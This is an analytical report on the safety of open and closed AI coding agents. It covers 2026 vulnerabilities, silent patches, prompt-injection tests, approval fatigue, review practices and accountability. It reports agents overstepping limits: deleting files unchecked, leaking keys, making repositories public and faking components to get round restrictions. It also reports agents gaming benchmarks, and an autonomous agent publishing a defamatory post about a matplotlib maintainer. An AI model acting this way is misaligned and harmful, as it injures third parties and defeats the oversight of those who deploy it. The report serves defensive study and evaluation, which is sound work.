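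The attack is significantly limited because an ordinary download through Git does not include the harmful settings. They are included when someone shares the whole project folder, for instance as an archive. Many developers rarely open projects that arrive as archives, though a consultant might receive them from clients every week.

*Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026) notes that VS Code had already dealt with this problem in 2021, when it stopped running Git in untrusted projects. Claude Code's developers instead removed dangerous settings in each place where the program called Git. A later feature called Git without the full protection and was still vulnerable on 1 September 2026. An update from November 2025 had fixed the original problem by stopping Claude Code from making the check before the user accepted the project, but Manifold found the same behaviour in a version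 from June 2026. VS Code's fix is safer because one rule covers every feature, including future ones.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*, Cursor's command-line agent had a related flaw that let a project run commands before the agent asked whether the user trusted the project. The commands ran outside the sandbox even if the user had switched it on. The attack also worked with an ordinary Git download.

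### Repairs in open and closed agents

If publishing a harness made it less secure, we might expect open agents to have more serious flaws or slower repairs. The 2026 cases allow a rough comparison of repairs and of whether developers told their users. One measure of disclosure is whether a flaw has a CVE, a public record that gives it a standard number so scanning software can find affected versions.

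| Agent | Harness | Flaw | Repair | Notice to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Open | Plugin versions | Fixed by 12 August; reported in June | Line in the list of changes |
| Gemini CLI | Open | Plugin versions | None planned | No advisory found |
| Codex | Open | Project settings | Fixed by 12 August | CVEs on 1 September |
| Goose | Open | Project settings | Fixed by 2 September | Advisory and CVE |
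| Qwen Code | Open | Project settings | None by 1 September | None reported |
| Hermes Agent | Open | Project settings | None by 1 September | CVE, but no reply from the project |
| OpenCode | Open | Sign-in | Fixed in 30 days | None; described as a code clean-up |
| Claude Code | Closed | Plugin versions | Fixed by 17 June; reported in June | Absent from the release notes |
| GitHub Copilot | Closed | Plugin versions | None by 21 September | No advisory found |
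| Claude Code | Closed | Project settings, two flaws | One fixed; one open on 1 September | Absent from the release notes |
| Cursor | Closed | Project settings | Fixed by 2 September | No advisory found |
| Cursor | Closed | Commands before trust | Fixed in three days | No advisory |
| Grok Build | Unclassified | Project settings | None by 1 September | None reported |

Developers had fixed four of the seven flaws in open agents and four of the six in closed ones by the last date reported for each. Adding Grok Build to either group makes that group's record slightly worse. There are too few cases to distinguish the two groups.

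Response times varied widely among both the vendors and the open projects. AIR told all four vendors about the plugin flaw in June, and Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) gives the dates of their responses. Anthropic released its fix on 16 June. AIR confirmed OpenAI's fix on 12 August, at most about ten weeks after the report. Microsoft, which owns Copilot, had not released a fix by 21 September. Among the open projects, Goose acknowledged Manifold's report and fixed the flaw, while Hermes Agent hadn't assessed it after Manifold contacted the project six times through five channels. The number of people available to handle reports probably affects response times more than the licence does.

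An open licence gives users another way to get a flaw fixed. Google decided not to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product for most users. Anyone may add the missing check to a copy and share it, which Copilot's users can't legally do because that program is closed. But someone has to do the work, and users have to hear about the fixed copy and trust whoever made it.

### Silent repairs

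The developers of the open agents were somewhat better at announcing fixes. Two of their four fixes had CVEs, and a third appeared in a public changelog. The reports mention no public notice for any of the four fixes in closed agents. However, all four came from Anthropic and Cursor, so the difference may reflect those two companies' habits rather than closed development in general.

Developers of open-source agents can also fix a flaw without disclosing it. Pillar Security reported the sign-in flaw to Anomaly, the company behind OpenCode, on 29 August. Anomaly fixed it on 28 September but described the change as a reorganisation of the code for opening a browser. It published no advisory and requested no CVE. Poireault (2026) reports in *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* that Pillar Security announced the flaw three weeks after the fix and warned that scanners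 would not find the affected versions.

Anomaly argued that a malicious service is "outside our trust boundary" because the user chooses which services to connect. The argument has some merit, since no agent can make a hostile tool safe to use. But the harm here came from OpenCode's own handling of the sign-in, before the developer had used any of the service's tools. The Hacker News also points out that an almost identical flaw in another program received a CVE in 2025. Anomaly doesn't appear to hide flaws as a general policy, since it published advisories for other OpenCode flaws in 2026, but it disputed that this one was its responsibility.

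Closed-source vendors set similar limits on what counts as a security flaw. Cursor fixed the flaw that let commands run before the trust question, then closed the report as "informative", a label for reports with no security impact. xAI used the same label for an earlier report of the project-settings flaw in Grok Build, according to paddo, and that flaw still worked two months later.

A silent fix protects people who install every update immediately. It does less for a company that tests each version first and prioritizes security fixes, because the company isn't told that this update contains one. Developers sometimes delay an announcement so that attackers don't learn of a flaw before most users have updated. That reasoning is weaker for an open project, because attackers can study the public fix. OpenAI appears to have delayed too. It released a Codex version with the fix for the project-settings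 flaw before 12 August but published the CVEs on 1 September. By then, users had at least had time to update.

### What the number of known flaws can't show

Counting known flaws is a poor way to compare open and closed agents, because researchers can examine open code more easily. If a program has N flaws and researchers find and report each one with probability d, then

expected known flaws = N × d

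If half of an open agent's 10 flaws were known (d = 0.5), it would have five known flaws. A closed agent with 20 flaws and d = 0.2 would have four known flaws, so it would look slightly safer despite having twice as many flaws in total.

Nobody knows d for any real agent, but an accidental leak showed that access to the code can help outsiders find flaws. On 31 March 2026, someone noticed that a file in Claude Code's public package exposed its source code, according to Phoenix Security's *Claude Code leak to vulnerability*. Phoenix Security ran the code through software that looks for likely mistakes, narrowed more than 100 results to eight possible flaws, and reported three. The flaws existed before the leak, but outsiders learned of more of them because they could read the code. Anthropic defended some of the behaviour as intentional, so the count of three is debatable.

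Adversa AI's survey covered only open agents, so its finding that filters failed in 10 of 11 doesn't show whether closed agents' filters work better. Data on closed agents' repair times are also incomplete, because a vendor can find and fix a flaw internally without outsiders knowing it existed.

Several flaws were also easy to find without reading the code. Five of Manifold's eight reports on project settings were duplicates, so others had already found the same problems, and attackers may well have found them too. Keeping the harness closed offers little protection against flaws like these.

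The 2026 cases therefore show neither that open agents are less secure nor that public inspection has made them safer. The plugin flaw was in two open harnesses whose code anyone could read, but it was a security company that reported it.

### Harm without an attacker

An agent can also do damage when nobody is trying to deceive it. It might delete files it should have kept, do more than the user asked, or work around a restriction that prevents it from finishing. Some agents in the SWE-Bench Pro V2 tests worked around a restriction by faking a component they couldn't download.

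In *OpenAgentSafety* (2025), Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues measured unsafe behaviour in 356 tasks, most of them office and programming work. They wrote 80 by hand, used GPT-4o to create variations with different people and circumstances, and checked every variation. The agents ran in OpenHands, inside a container with a real shell, files and browser, and used local copies of file-sharing, code-hosting and work-tracking websites. In some tasks, a language model played a colleague or customer who could exchange messages with the agent.

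Each task contained an opportunity to cause harm, such as exposing employees' personal details or deleting important files. A script checked whether the harm had happened, and GPT-4.1 read the record of each run to look for attempts as well. Some agents got stuck before they reached the dangerous part of a task, so the rates from both checks cover only the runs that reached it.

| Model (all in OpenHands) | Never reached the danger | Unsafe, judged by GPT-4.1 | Harm found by script |
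|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.7% | 49.1% | 49.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 40.3% | 51.2% | 32.9% |
| GPT-5 | 34.8% | 52.6% | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.3% | 62.2% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.9% | 62.8% | 32.8% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 65.8% | 32.6% |
| o3-mini | 43.3% | 72.7% | 32.3% |

As judged by GPT-4.1, the two Claude models and GPT-5 were significantly safer than the other four. Differences within each group were not significant. The two open-weight models, both from DeepSeek, were in the less safe group along with two closed models from OpenAI. All seven ran in the same open harness, so the results can't show whether open harnesses are safer than closed ones.

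The scripts give a less reassuring picture of the newer models. Combining the first and last columns gives the share of all tasks that ended in harm. For GPT-5, this is

(1 − 0.348) × 0.522 ≈ 34%

The figure for Claude Sonnet 4 is about 30%, while the other five models range from 17% to 20%. The most likely explanation is that the older models attempted many harmful actions without completing them. Better models make fewer unsafe attempts by GPT-4.1's count but complete more of them. The scripts could also account for part of the difference, since they often needed several revisions to recognise new kinds of unsafe behaviour.

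The tasks with a well-meaning user and no hostile colleague come closest to testing for harm without an attacker. The models behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of these. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the highest rate, 85.7%, although its rate was only 30% when the user openly asked for something harmful. Its training to refuse harmful requests apparently didn't help when the request was innocent and the danger lay in how the agent carried it out. Claude Sonnet 4 did much better than Sonnet 3.7 on the innocent requests and somewhat worse on the openly harmful ones.

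GPT-4o wrote a secret key directly into a project's code, where anyone with access to the code could read it. Most of the models ran a file-deleting script without first looking at its contents, and only Claude checked. Several made a private repository public because an employee the company had fired asked them to. The request involved no elaborate deception, and the models failed to check whether the person had the authority to make it.

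These rates don't estimate how often agents cause harm in everyday use, because every task contained a hazard and most real tasks don't. The models are also more than a year old. But within the test, the rates judged by GPT-4.1 are probably too low. Two people reviewed 100 of GPT-4o's runs. Of the runs that reached the danger, they rated 90.4% unsafe, while GPT-4.1 rated only 45.2% unsafe. GPT-4.1 often missed cases in which the agent carried out a harmful request without openly agreeing to it.

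Vijayvargiya and colleagues recommend stricter limits on high-risk tools, training on legal and organisational rules, and better tracking of what people want over a whole conversation. Anyone can add stricter tool limits to an open harness. A sandbox can protect the rest of a laptop from careless deletions as well as attacks, because it works regardless of why a command is harmful. However, it can't prevent harm within the work the agent is allowed to do. For example, an agent can write a secret key into a code file it has permission to change, and someone still has to notice the key in the patch.

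## What a safety review of an open agent should cover

A safety review examines and documents, before and after release, what harm an agent can do and what limits that harm. It has to cover a specific combination of harness version, model, default settings, extensions and environment, such as a bare laptop or a Docker container. Changing any of these can make the agent more or less safe, and users of an open agent can change all of them.

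### Why model reports and code audits fall short

Settings alone can greatly affect an agent's safety. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, planted hostile instructions in material that agents would read while working. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 19.03% of the attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when Codex gave it full access to the computer, compared with 5.83% when Codex's automatic review of actions was on. Both tests used the same model and the same version of Codex, so no one could have predicted both results from a safety report on the model alone.

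An audit of the harness code would not reveal differences in safety between models. OpenAgentSafety, for example, found clear differences in unsafe behaviour among models running in the same harness, OpenHands.

Maintainers can't test every combination of model, permission policy and environment. Five models, three policies and two environments already make 30 combinations, and OpenHands supports far more than five models. A realistic plan is to test the default combination thoroughly, state that the result applies only to it, and run smaller checks on other popular combinations.

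### What developers publish now

The AI Agent Index is a public database of what developers disclose about their agents. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) presents the first edition, which covered 67 agents, most of them for software engineering or operating a computer. It found plenty of information about what the agents could do but little about how developers managed the risks.

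The next edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), covers 30 widely used agents in more depth. The researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent, such as sandboxing, internal test results and outside testing. They found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. A developer may have run tests without publishing them, so an empty entry doesn't prove that nobody checked.

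Only four of the 30 agents had a system card (a developer's report on risks and tests) for the agent itself and not just its model. Of the seven agents with open harnesses, only Codex had such a card, and it was also the only one with documented outside testing. More of the agents, 18 of the 30, paid for reports of security flaws or had a formal process for receiving them.

The index leaves out agents that can only write code, and OpenHands, OpenCode, Cline and Goose are not among its seven open harnesses. Some of these projects publish useful safety information. A copy of OpenCode's security policy warns that the agent has no sandbox and that its permission prompts keep users informed but don't isolate anything. Users can learn from this what protection to add, but it isn't a test result. Wang and colleagues evaluated the OpenHands SDK on reliability, storage overhead, continuous testing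 and capability benchmarks, none of which measures unsafe actions.

Coding leaderboards add little to a safety review. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* shows how often an agent or its provider refuses a task on safety grounds, but it treats a lower rate as better. Some of its tasks involve legitimate security work, and a refusal that ends an attempt scores zero. The leaderboard also shows how often agents cheated to pass, for example by editing the tests, but this measures only their conduct towards the benchmark. The leaderboard does not measure deleted files, leaked keys or resistance to prompt injection.

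### Eight items to test

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published in October 2026 by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, covers part of what a review needs. It sets out ten voluntary practices, including technical controls, monitoring, keeping evidence, shutting down unwanted activity and notifying those affected. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, so volunteer projects would have to adapt them.

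In the table below, the items on isolation, logs and disclosure follow that guidance most closely. The item on signed releases and extensions is an inference from the 2026 plugin flaws. The specific tests are a synthesis, not an official standard.

| Item | Test | Evidence to publish | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default permissions | Install a fresh copy and try each kind of action | Which actions ran, asked or failed | Settings that users change later |
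| Isolation | Try to read, write and connect outside the allowed area with every tool | Results for each tool and operating system | Harm inside the allowed area |
| Credentials and network | Plant fake keys and watch where they turn up | Prompts, logs and outgoing connections | Misuse of a key that the task needs |
| Prompt injection | Plant hostile instructions in bug reports, web pages and tool output | Success rate and number of distinct attacks | New kinds of attack |
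| Unsafe actions | Set ordinary tasks that contain a hazard | Unsafe rate and completion rate together | Hazards missing from the tasks |
| Logs and undo | Stop a run midway, reconstruct it and restore the files | Time taken and anything lost | Effects outside the computer |
| Signed releases and extensions | Alter a file and try to install it | Whether the installer refused | Harmful code from the rightful author |
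| Disclosure and updates | Compare past security fixes with public notices | Response times and a list of fixes | Flaws that nobody has reported |

A release's cryptographic signature lets an installer check that the file came from the holder of a particular key and hasn't changed since it was signed. The signature doesn't show that the code is safe, and anyone who steals the key can use it to sign any file.

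### Permission policies and approval fatigue

A permission policy determines which actions run immediately, which need a person's approval and which the harness refuses. OpenHands' *Security* describes a default policy based on risk ratings. Reading a file is low risk, editing one is medium, and deleting one or running a system command is high. Low- and medium-risk actions run immediately, while high-risk and unrated ones wait for the user's approval.

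When fixing the leap-year bug, the agent could therefore edit `is_leap` without asking but would need approval to delete the file. It could also write a secret key into the code without asking, unless the model rated that edit unusually high.

The risk ratings come from the same model that proposes the actions. This saves time and money, but the model may rate its own harmful action as low risk if a hostile bug report has deceived it. OpenHands' *Security & Action Confirmation* acknowledges the problem and offers extra checks that compare actions with fixed patterns. When the checks disagree, the highest rating counts. The patterns can't catch every new threat, so the guide recommends using Docker as well.

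The two OpenHands pages also give conflicting descriptions of the rating system. One describes a separate model that reviews each action, while the other describes a system with no additional model calls. According to the guide, developers must set up both the ratings and the approval policy, because switching on one doesn't change the other. A reviewer should therefore test an installed copy and not rely on the documentation.

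Even a well-designed policy fails if people approve everything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests stop paying close attention to them. In a study for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests in a coding session. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

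Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so the two together would have blocked 89.6%. Anthropic published these results while promoting the classifier, and the testers might have taken more care with their own projects.

Another study also found that people approve harmful actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated day of agent work. Some approved each action, some relied on an automatic reviewer, and some wrote standing rules in advance. According to the summary in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the standing rules blocked the fewest actions that went beyond the user's request. People had explicitly approved most of those actions when the agent asked.

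Apart from fatigue, users may decide badly because a request doesn't give them enough information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the harness had approved actions automatically, and 31 involved uninformative requests. A request to run a setup script, for example, may show the script's name but not what the script will do.

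After interviewing 18 software practitioners and surveying 115, Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools show whether an action can be undone and not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) similarly warns that "always allow" options quietly widen an agent's access.

Reviewers should test the agent both with its default settings and as people use it. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had switched off its permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A reviewer can click "don't ask again" once and record which other commands then run without approval. The review should also report how many permission requests a typical task produces, since a policy that constantly interrupts people may soon stop protecting them.

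### Isolation, keys and hostile text

A sandbox works whether or not the user is paying attention. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes an `Auto` setting in which Codex must ask before it edits files outside the project folder or uses the network. A reviewer can try each forbidden action and see whether the sandbox stops it.

The review should test the agent with the extensions and network access that people need for real work. Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs its own configuration. If a test finds no problems with the network off, that doesn't show the agent is safe for a user who has turned it on to install packages.

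Removing a key protects it better than hiding it. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex makes stored secrets available during setup and deletes them before the agent starts work. OpenHands gives a key to a tool only when the tool runs, and masks the key in the output. Masking keeps the key out of the model's prompt, but the tool can still misuse it. If a task requires a key, the user can limit the damage by choosing one that expires quickly and allows only that task. NIST has begun publishing advice on agents' identities and access rights, including *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

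Trajectory Labs' test is a useful template for reviewing prompt injection. It used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times. In real use, a successful attack would have caused serious harm, such as leaking private data or enabling fraud. With Claude Code's automatic checks on, none of the 720 attempts on each of three Claude models succeeded.

Anthropic commissioned the test, which included a competitor's product. The agents also used a special browser connection that lacked the protections in the vendors' own browser extensions. These are good reasons to have someone else repeat the test, but the large difference between Codex's two settings is still worth knowing.

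Reviewers also need to choose which attacks to include. In November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to reduce their effects, with comments open until 18 December. Reviewers could use it to find kinds of attack they had left out, but not to estimate how often those attacks would succeed against an agent.

### Unsafe actions, logs and recovery

Tests for harm that occurs without an attacker should resemble the user's normal work, with hazards added. A review should always report the unsafe rate beside the completion rate, because an agent that gets stuck before reaching the hazard can look safe. Many agents got stuck this way in OpenAgentSafety.

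A safety review should also grade the severity of harm, since a simple count would give an overwritten scratch file the same weight as a lost database. Anthropic used a scale from 0 for a reversible change to local files, through 7 for damage such as deleting rows from a live database, to 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company. It applied the scale to sessions that its safety system had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic checks. The checks may not have caused the difference, because different kinds of users may have chosen each mode.

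Investigators need a reliable log to establish what happened. OpenHands' software can't rewrite its event log, but an agent with full access to the computer might still be able to delete the log files, so it would be safer to keep a copy where the agent can't reach it. The three US agencies also recommend checking that containment works before restarting an agent after an incident.

Users also need a way to stop an agent. Staufer and colleagues found documented pause or stop controls for 20 of the 30 agents. Four that could run autonomously had none, including two with open harnesses, Alibaba's MobileAgent and n8n. Undoing the damage may be harder than stopping the agent. Git can restore code that the developer has committed, but it can't recover uncommitted work or make a key secret again after the agent has published it.

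### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose the maintainers of an open agent want to claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs include an unsafe action. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs are all clean is

(1 − p)^n

For p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, this is 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, 3,000 clean runs would happen at most about 5% of the time, so the maintainers could make their claim with 95% confidence after seeing them. This is an example of the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on the rate at about 3/n after n clean independent runs. With one unsafe run, they would need about 4,700 runs in total to support the same claim.

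Wang and colleagues estimate that a large benchmark evaluation costs $100 to $1,000. If each evaluation covered 500 tasks, 3,000 runs would cost as much as six evaluations, or $600 to $6,000. A funded project could afford that, but a volunteer with several models to test might not.

Repeating the same tasks gives weaker evidence than running new ones, because an agent that handles a task safely once will probably do so again. If Trajectory Labs' 720 clean attempts were all independent, they would support an upper limit on the failure rate of 3/720, or about 0.4%. If the ten attempts at each scenario always had the same result, there would be only 72 independent results and the limit would be about 4%. Neither limit is low enough to support a claim of 1 in 1,000.

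The graders can also miss unsafe actions. In OpenAgentSafety's check of GPT-4o, an AI grader found only half as many unsafe runs as human reviewers. With a grader that misses half the unsafe runs, the maintainers would need about 6,000 apparently clean runs. The tasks must also resemble what users do, since 3,000 safe bug fixes are little evidence that an agent can safely manage a live database.

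Even a true rate of 1 unsafe run in 1,000 may be too high for a popular agent. At 100,000 runs a day, about 100 would include unsafe actions. A sandbox and a way to recover are just as necessary when the rate is low.

### Changes that weaken the result

The results of the 3,000 runs apply only to the combination of model and harness that the maintainers tested. A new model may choose different actions even if the harness is unchanged, as Liu and Han's experiment suggests. A provider may also update a closed model without changing its name, so the review should record the exact version wherever the provider offers one.

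Changes to default settings can matter as much, as the two Codex results show. Those results were soon out of date, because Trajectory Labs tested the version available on 17 July 2026 and OpenAI released a new version of its automatic reviewer about a week before Anthropic published the figures on 7 August.

After a small change, maintainers can rerun only the tests it is likely to affect. They then rely on their own judgement that everything else works as before. That is reasonable for a new menu colour, but risky for a new tool or a change to how the harness shortens its history.

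A self-modifying agent is harder to test, because the 3,000 runs may come from many different versions. The Darwin Gödel Machine's main experiment had 80 rounds, each of which could produce a new agent. Testing each agent 3,000 times would take up to 240,000 runs, and the next round could produce another untested version. It makes more sense to concentrate on limits that the agent can't edit, such as an external sandbox, a separate permission policy and keys with narrow access. If the agent can rewrite those too, a review of an earlier version offers little assurance.

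### Before release or continuously

A review before release can stop a dangerous default from reaching any users, but it also delays useful changes, including security fixes, and takes time from maintainers who may be unpaid. According to OpenCode's policy, the project receives large numbers of unacceptable reports that it doesn't have the resources to review, and submitting one can lead to a ban. A long mandatory review would add to the maintainers' workload.

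Continuous public review spreads the work out and can catch problems that appear after release. Wang and colleagues already test OpenHands' basic functions this way. Quick tests with a simulated model run on every change. Tests with real models run daily, take less than five minutes and cost $0.50 to $3 per run. The expensive benchmarks run only on request.

Safety tests could follow the same schedule. Most checks of permissions, isolation and signatures don't need a real model, so they could run on every change. A small set of injection tests could run daily, and the full review could come before a major release or a change of default model. An urgent security fix could go out after the quick checks, and the remaining tests could run afterwards.

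If continuous testing raises many false alarms, maintainers may start to dismiss them without looking, a problem similar to approval fatigue. Fewer tests with clear consequences would probably work better than a long list of warnings.

Modified copies of an agent can skip both kinds of review. Someone who copies a reviewed harness, removes its sandbox and publishes it under a new name could cite the original results. The original project can't prevent this, but it can publish its tests with the code so that the new maintainers, or their users, can rerun them on the copy. Outsiders can't test a closed agent as thoroughly.

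Any published review can give false assurance. Staufer and colleagues warn regulators and buyers about relying on documents that cover only the model, and a badge marked "reviewed" could mislead them in the same way. A published result should list its date, the exact combination tested and the changes that would make it out of date.

### A shared safety leaderboard

A safety leaderboard could give developers a reason to fix safety problems that current rankings don't measure. It could also show users large differences in safety between agents. About 100 independent runs per agent would usually be enough to tell a 19% attack success rate from a 6% one.

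A safety leaderboard would be much less useful for ranking agents that are already fairly safe. To distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from 2 in 1,000 about 80% of the time, the organisers would need around 23,500 independent runs of each agent. With fewer runs, the order at the top would be largely due to chance. The leaderboard could instead report which agents meet a minimum standard, without ranking those that do.

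Developers could easily game a score based only on safety, because an agent that refuses every task never does anything unsafe. Reporting the completion rate beside the rate of unsafe behaviour would expose this. A developer could also submit a strict configuration that nobody uses, so the organisers should test the default settings themselves.

Publishing attack scenarios would encourage developers to tune their defences to them. A test by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, suggests that hidden scenarios help. Apollo gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks to learn from and kept another back. Once strengthened, Anthropic's classifier caught about half of the hidden attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had caught before. The improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic had seen, which a public test set couldn't have shown.

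Agents may also cheat on benchmarks without help from their developers. NIST describes coding agents that found information about later fixes in a project's Git history. Its staff checked each reported case but cautioned that their search could have missed others. A safety leaderboard would need the same scrutiny of complete run records, and new scenarios to replace those that leak. With those precautions, it would probably do more good than harm, mainly by exposing agents with poor defaults. It could not replace a review of the extensions, keys and permissions in a particular user's installation.

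## Who answers for an open agent

Someone has to pay for an agent's safety review, act on the problems it finds and deal with any harm the agent causes. For a commercial product, that is usually the seller, but an open agent may not have one. Volunteers can write the harness, a company abroad can run the model, and a stranger can combine the two and give the result its own GitHub account.

### What each party can do

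| Party | Can see | Can prevent | Can repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainers of the harness | Code and bug reports, but seldom how people use it | Dangerous defaults | New versions, but not copies already installed |
| Sponsoring company or foundation | The same, plus records from any service it hosts | Releases without a review, if it pays for one | Slow fixes, by paying for staff |
| Model provider | Requests sent to its own model | Some harmful requests | Stolen or abused access, by blocking it |
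| Code host or extension registry | Uploaded files and account activity | Known malicious uploads | Bad listings and accounts, by removing them |
| Deployer | Settings, keys and complete logs | Access that the agent doesn't need | Most damage to its own systems |
| User | The task, approval requests and results | Actions that need approval | Bad patches, by rejecting them |

The deployer is whoever installs the agent, chooses its settings and gives it access keys, while the user gives it tasks. On a personal laptop they are usually the same person. In a company, one department may deploy an agent for hundreds of developers who don't know which keys it has.

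A registry can stop a malicious upload before it reaches anyone, but not every registry vets uploads. In *Cerebrum (AIOS SDK)*, Rama, Mei and Zhang (2025) present a public hub for sharing agents and tools. The hub shows each agent's source code and version history, and the software checks that downloads are intact. But Rama and colleagues acknowledge that the hub has no formal process for vetting uploaded agents, and they suggest security scans and compliance checks as future work.

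The table leaves out people who never chose to use the agent but have to deal with what it does.

### The matplotlib case

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun opened a pull request intended to make the library slightly faster. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, noted that the code was clearly AI-generated and that the account seemed to run on OpenClaw, free software for running agents with little supervision.

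Shambaugh closed the request. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires a human who understands the change to be involved in any new code. The maintainers had also reserved this task for beginners. Shambaugh had spent longer writing it up than he would have spent making the change, because the task was meant to teach them. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain depended too much on the particular machine, so they wouldn't have accepted the change from anyone.

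The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words under the name MJ Rathbun. In it, the agent accused Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity, used his past contributions to call him a hypocrite, and included invented details. The agent later posted an apology but left the original post up. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent. The news site Ars Technica also published an article containing AI-invented quotations attributed to him, and later retracted the article.

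Activity records that Shambaugh published show the account working at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The attack appeared eight hours into that period, and the account kept working for the remaining 51 or so. Such regular activity is good evidence that software was running the account, but it doesn't show whether a person ordered the attack.

The operator eventually came forward anonymously. The operator's statement, which Shambaugh reproduces, described a "social experiment" in which the agent would find and fix bugs in scientific software. The operator had told the agent to blog often and, when it reported comments on its pull requests, usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. After the agent reported the negative reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional" and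 left it running for six days after the attack.

The agent's personality file described it as a programming god and included an instruction not to "stand down" if it was right, but also instructions not to be offensive or leak private information. It contained none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safety training. Shambaugh, who was the target of the attack, estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote it without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. Outsiders can't verify the operator's story because the only activity logs available to them come from GitHub.

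### Who could have stopped it

Matplotlib's maintainers could reject the code but had no control over the blog. OpenClaw's developers could change future versions, but people had already installed the software on hundreds of thousands of computers. The operator had switched between models from several providers, so no one company saw everything the agent was doing. GitHub was better placed to intervene because the agent used it for the pull request, the comments and the blog. It could have suspended the account after a complaint, though it could hardly have known about the attack beforehand.

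The operator could have required approval before each post, read the blog, deleted the attack or switched the agent off. The agent ran in a sandbox, on a virtual machine with its own accounts. This protected the operator's personal data but not Shambaugh, because the agent had permission to publish.

The operator had the most control and was the hardest party to identify. Anyone could install OpenClaw without registering. A model provider might have had the operator's payment details, but an outsider wouldn't have known which provider to ask. Shambaugh got a partial remedy only because the operator chose to contact him. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the account then went quiet.

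### The load on maintainers

Most agent-written contributions don't lead to a public attack, but someone has to read them. Shambaugh describes a surge of poor-quality code that strains matplotlib's reviewers. He says this code used to come from people pasting in AI output, and fully autonomous agents had begun to appear only weeks before the attack.

Writing a pull request has become much cheaper than reviewing one. If each review takes t minutes and a project accepts a share a of the requests, then

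review time per accepted change = t / a

Gorinova and colleagues cite acceptance rates of 35% to 64%. At those rates, if each review took 20 minutes, maintainers would spend between 31 and 57 minutes reviewing for each change they accepted. The actual time may be lower, because some submissions take only seconds to reject. But more submissions still mean more work, even if their quality stays the same.

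Security reports cause a similar problem but are more urgent. OpenCode's maintainers can't keep up with the unacceptable reports they receive, and a genuine one may get lost among them. Meanwhile, attackers need less and less time to exploit a disclosed flaw, according to InfoQ.

Matplotlib asks contributors to show that they understand their code. This rule is fairer than judging whether the text looks AI-written, and it lets people use agents responsibly. But a contributor can have a model answer the reviewer's questions. One reader of Shambaugh's blog suggested charging about $100 for each pull request from an agent. The fee would shift some of the burden to the deployer, but it would be hard to enforce against agents that don't identify themselves, and it could exclude students who disclose that they used an agent.

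### The EU AI Act

European law now has detailed rules on open-source AI, but the way they divide responsibility leaves gaps for coding agents. The AI Act defines a provider as someone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under their own name, "whether for payment or free of charge" (SpringLex, *Article 2 Scope*, 2024). Giving an agent away therefore doesn't by itself put its developer outside the Act.

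A separate exemption covers AI systems released under free and open-source licences. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists it as one of four open-source exemptions in the Act. The exemption does not cover high-risk systems, prohibited uses or systems subject to the transparency rules in Article 50. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls it "surprisingly limited".

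An agent that fixes date libraries is unlikely to be high-risk or prohibited. Article 50 is more relevant because it covers systems that interact directly with people, as well as those that generate synthetic content. An agent that discusses its pull requests with maintainers might well fall under it. An open harness that calls a closed model also doesn't fit the exemption neatly, since only part of the working system has an open licence.

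The EU AI Act treats general-purpose models separately from the systems built on them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 104* says that a model's provider can avoid some transparency duties by releasing it under an open licence and publishing its weights, architecture and information on its use. This exception does not apply if the model presents a systemic risk, meaning that its capabilities could cause serious harm on a large scale. inno3's *Open Source et IA* explains that providers of open models must still comply with copyright rules and publish a summary of their training data. A volunteer who writes a harness for the model does not take on these duties.

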